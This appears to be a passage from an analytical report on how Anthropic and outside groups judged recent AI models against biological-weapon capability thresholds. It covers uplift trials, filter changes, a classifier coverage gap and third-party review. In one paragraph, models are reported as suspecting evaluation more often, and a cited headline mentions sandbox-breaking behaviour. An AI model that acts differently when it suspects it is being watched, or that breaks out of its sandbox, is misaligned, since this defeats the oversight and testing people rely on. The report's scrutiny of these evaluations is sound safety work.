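Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about its later models. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It said it was uncertain how much the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 might speed up people with expertise. In September, it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic again found that the model fell short of CB-2, after exercises in which teams spent 16 hours on scientific problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September.

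Both figures are far below the 72.5 days for the weaker Mythos 5. The newer models are presumably no less helpful, so most of the difference must come from the tasks or the graders. Estimates of time saved are therefore useful only for comparing models on the same exercise.

One new result points away from CB-2. Specialists in bacterial viruses wrote the highest-rated report, whereas generalists wrote the top one in June. Most participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other), but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

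thezvi agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it. For Opus 4, the company had at least published a limit of 2.8 times the control group's score. For CB-2, it has published marks of notable capability on the automated tests, and models have passed several of them without triggering the threshold. Each new model improves a little on the last, and thezvi doubts that the current method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

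Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic has narrowed what its biology filters block. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks doesn't necessarily mean more danger if the filters have become more accurate, but outsiders have only Anthropic's claim as evidence.

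A filter also works only when it is switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap to the public in its August 2026 Risk Report, and revised its own February verdict because of the gap.

### Who can check these judgements

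For the tests of Mythos 5, Deloitte supplied red-teamers, Frontier Design ran the crop-disease exercise and Dyno graded the sequence designs. Each of these outside firms saw one part of the evidence, and Anthropic combined the parts into a verdict. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, but the work that Anthropic credits to it concerned computer security and the model's behaviour and reasoning. The institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but Help Net Security does not report which of them examined biology.

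The review of the Mythos 5.1 decision agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but calls the lack of an independent biological assessment highly concerning. Much of the evidence is the opinion of a few people. According to the review, some exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It recommends letting a third party see all the private data behind a decision, ask questions and publish its conclusions, and cites SecureBio's work on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports as an example to follow. This would keep hazardous details private while giving the public a second opinion based on the same evidence.

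SecureBio, an outside group, had only a week to test GPT-5.5 before its release. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience questioned the model and judged its scientific reasoning impressive. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study that scientists had gone on to do.

This observation is more relevant to novel threats than another high VCT score, because the model could not have looked up the plan. But it is a single case, and the model was building on existing work. SecureBio found that the model tended to discuss concepts while withholding practical details. SecureBio thought this would limit the help to novices, but experienced people might still benefit from high-level direction and advice on using biological design tools. It concluded that helping experts with sophisticated planning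 "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

SecureBio did not say whether GPT-5.5 had reached OpenAI's Critical level, and the model's frequent refusals would have made that hard to judge. To assess a model against an expert-level threshold, outside evaluators would need a version trained not to refuse, more time and probably more specialists.

Without a wet-lab trial involving experts, even an outside assessor with full access to a developer's files would be judging plans and designs that no one had tried out.
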